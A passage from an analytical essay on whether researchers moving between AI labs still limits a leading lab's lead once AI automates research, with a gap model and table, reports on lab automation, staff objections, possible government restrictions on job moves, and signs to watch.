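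Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so four times as much work with the same compute finds improvements only twice as fast. Finding them two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the work needed to perhaps ten times as much. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

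Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If so, a rival that hired Anthropic's people would also need models and chips of similar quality to match the speedup. The Wall Street stars who lost access to their old bank's assistants and data had a mild version of this problem.

A researcher who leaves Anthropic for a rival can still use the models Anthropic sells, because the rival can rent them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much harder to see if you look only at Anthropic's public models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A departing researcher loses access to the models a lab hasn't yet released, and this loss grows the longer the lab uses a model internally before selling it.

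### What a faster leader does to the gap

In the gap model described earlier, *s* is the leader's own yearly progress and *d* is the share of the gap closed by leaks each year. The gap is (*s* − 1)/*d* units, and the lag in years is the gap divided by *s*.

The table shows what could happen if AI made the leader much faster. For example, leaks would halve if job moves had accounted for half of them and automation left people with no useful knowledge to take to a new employer. In the last row, the follower's research also speeds up, so the gap is the difference between the two labs' rates, divided by *d*.

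| Case | Leader's units a year | Follower's own units a year | *d* | Gap in units | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | About 19 months |
| Only the leader speeds up, and leaks halve | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 16 | About 38 months |
| Both labs go five times faster | 7.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 months |

The lag stays below 1/*d* years however fast the leader goes, because it equals (*s* − 1)/*s* multiplied by 1/*d*, and (*s* − 1)/*s* is always less than one. With *d* at 0.5, the follower is always less than two years behind. But the gap in capability has no such limit. If the leader made ten units a year instead of five, the lag would grow only slightly, to about 22 months, while the gap would more than double, to 18 units.

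Leaks therefore still limit how far ahead a lab can be in time, even after they stop limiting how far ahead it can be in capability. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether dominance comes from being years ahead or from being able to do much more, which Kokotajlo left open.

The gap would also take years to reach the sizes in the table. Suppose the leader's rate jumped from 1.5 to five units a year. After 12 months, the gap would have grown from one unit to about 3.8 with *d* at 0.5, to about 4.3 if leaks halved, and to five with no leaks. Job moves can therefore do little within a year to limit the lead of a lab that suddenly speeds up, because leaks take time to narrow the gap.

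The lag would hardly reflect the change at first. With *d* at 0.5, it would grow from eight months to nine in the first year, while the follower's gap in capability grew to almost four times its starting size.

A fivefold advantage is an assumption, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past and the gap depends on how fast Anthropic moves compared with its rivals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research is speeding up too, so the last row of the table may best describe the closest competitors. The middle rows are more likely for labs with weaker models and fewer chips. The person who presented OpenAI's figures said that recursive self-improvement would, by default, happen only inside a few frontier labs, according to 机器之心.

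### Why a few people might matter more

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

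Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions that the company's customers ran with its coding tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Most of those customers weren't training frontier models, but the same pattern at a lab would make its best researchers more valuable, because when someone directs 50 agents, a good choice of project improves the work of all 50.

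The labs seem to agree, at least for now. Axios noted in June that they were placing extraordinary value on the tiny number of people who know how to direct automated research. It added that competition for these people could intensify, because many in the industry expect models to start improving on their own soon, and researchers are deciding where they want to be when that happens.

One person can also be enough to carry a simple but decisive idea to a rival. Someone might know that a particular kind of practice task makes models much better at research, and could explain it to a new employer in a sentence. The old employer could call this a theft of trade secrets but would struggle to prove it. If the rival has capable agents, the agents could start testing the idea the same day and rebuild the necessary tools within a week or so. Resigning and negotiating a new contract would take as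 long as before, but automation would shorten the time a new hire needs to become useful.

Narayanan expects human work to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that people know how to specify. He thinks people would do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to describe. Knowing how to do that work sounds much like tacit knowledge. Fewer people would have it, so each departure could help a rival more.

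He also warns that ideas may become more alike as everyone uses similar models, which he sees as a threat to scientific progress. But if agents at different labs tend to have the same ideas, followers will independently discover the leader's methods more often, which would narrow the gap without anyone changing jobs.

This case for people weakens if AI becomes better than people at choosing what to do next. Anthropic has tested this by comparing Claude's suggestions with researchers' decisions at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next experiment is easier than choosing a research programme for the year, so the result doesn't show that Claude could replace a lab's research leaders.

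Forecasts of when AI could do most of the research differ widely. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The last part of a job is often the hardest to automate, so a few months of rapid growth are a poor basis for predicting when the whole job will be automated. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance that AI would outperform any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Researchers' freedom to change jobs could therefore remain an important limit on a lab's lead for one more year or for more than ten.

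### Staff who object

Researchers can also influence a lab without leaving it. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an Axios report from October, Curi (2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who have challenged executives at OpenAI and other labs. Curi attributes their power to the shortage of such researchers and the bidding wars of 2025. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who remained at the company endorsed the criticism.

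Some of this pressure seems to have worked. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff say they also helped persuade OpenAI to support new state AI laws instead of resisting them. It's hard to tell how much the staff achieved, because OpenAI says its policies follow from what it sees in its own technology, and a growing public backlash was pushing executives in the same direction.

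Curi adds that any deal between the companies would have to satisfy their top scientists. This would make it harder to merge two labs or carry out a merge-and-assist promise against the researchers' wishes, even if nobody had yet resigned.

Staff have influence inside a lab partly because they could leave. In November 2023, OpenAI could hardly have kept building models if nearly everyone had followed Altman to Microsoft. A mass resignation would do less harm to a lab whose agents could carry on most of the research for six months. Automation would therefore weaken researchers' influence inside the company as well as their effect on its rivals.

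Public criticism depends less on how hard someone is to replace. One well-informed person can alert legislators or the press, but only if that person still understands what the lab's systems are doing. Speaking out can also be risky. OpenAI fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

Objectors won't necessarily spread know-how, either. Someone who leaves because they think the whole industry is moving too fast may not want to work at another frontier lab. Their resignation slows the old lab slightly without helping anyone catch up.

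### If governments restrict movement

A government could restrict job moves far more than an employer can. California's section 16600 voids non-compete contracts, but a conflicting federal law would override it. If officials came to see frontier AI as a matter of national security, they could require researchers to hold security clearances or get permission before joining another company.

Export controls show how a milder rule might work. Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. If the government applied this rule to training methods, a lab might need a licence before a newly hired researcher from abroad could work on its best models.

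The wartime Manhattan Project went much further. The army kept many of the scientists at isolated sites, censored their mail and tried to tell each of them only what their job required. These measures prevented ordinary job moves much better than spying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design.

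Similar rules for AI could have the same uneven effect. They might keep the leader's know-how from domestic rivals while spies still passed it to foreign governments.

The effect would also depend on how many labs the rules covered. If researchers could move freely among five approved labs, each lab could still learn by hiring from the others, but a new company couldn't hire from any of them. If the government instead combined the labs into one programme, as it did with the wartime physicists, researchers who objected would have no rival lab to join.

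### Signs that the check is weakening

Several observations would help to show whether job moves still limit a lead.

| What to watch | If job moves are losing their effect | If they still limit a lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for people who direct research | It falls while spending on chips keeps growing | It stays high or rises |
| A team that leaves for a well-equipped rival | The rival gains little | The rival closes part of the gap |
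| A new method as important as reasoning | Rivals need more than a year to reproduce it | Rivals reproduce it within months |
| The share of research that AI does | It is much higher at the leading lab | It is similar at all the top labs |
| The leading lab's best models | They stay internal for a long time | Customers can use them soon after training |
| The gap in capability | It grows quickly, even if the lag in months barely changes | It stays roughly constant |

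No single sign would be enough. Pay could fall because investors lost interest in AI, or stay high because a lab wanted to avoid embarrassing departures before a public listing. Rivals might also reproduce a method quickly by copying a model's outputs, without hiring anyone. The second row of the table is the most direct test, but a team large enough to matter rarely moves all at once.

The share of research that AI does may be the most useful early sign, but outsiders can't yet compare it between labs because Anthropic estimates how much work Claude leads, while OpenAI counts the hours its agents run. Companies may also be slow to notice changes in their own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they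 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
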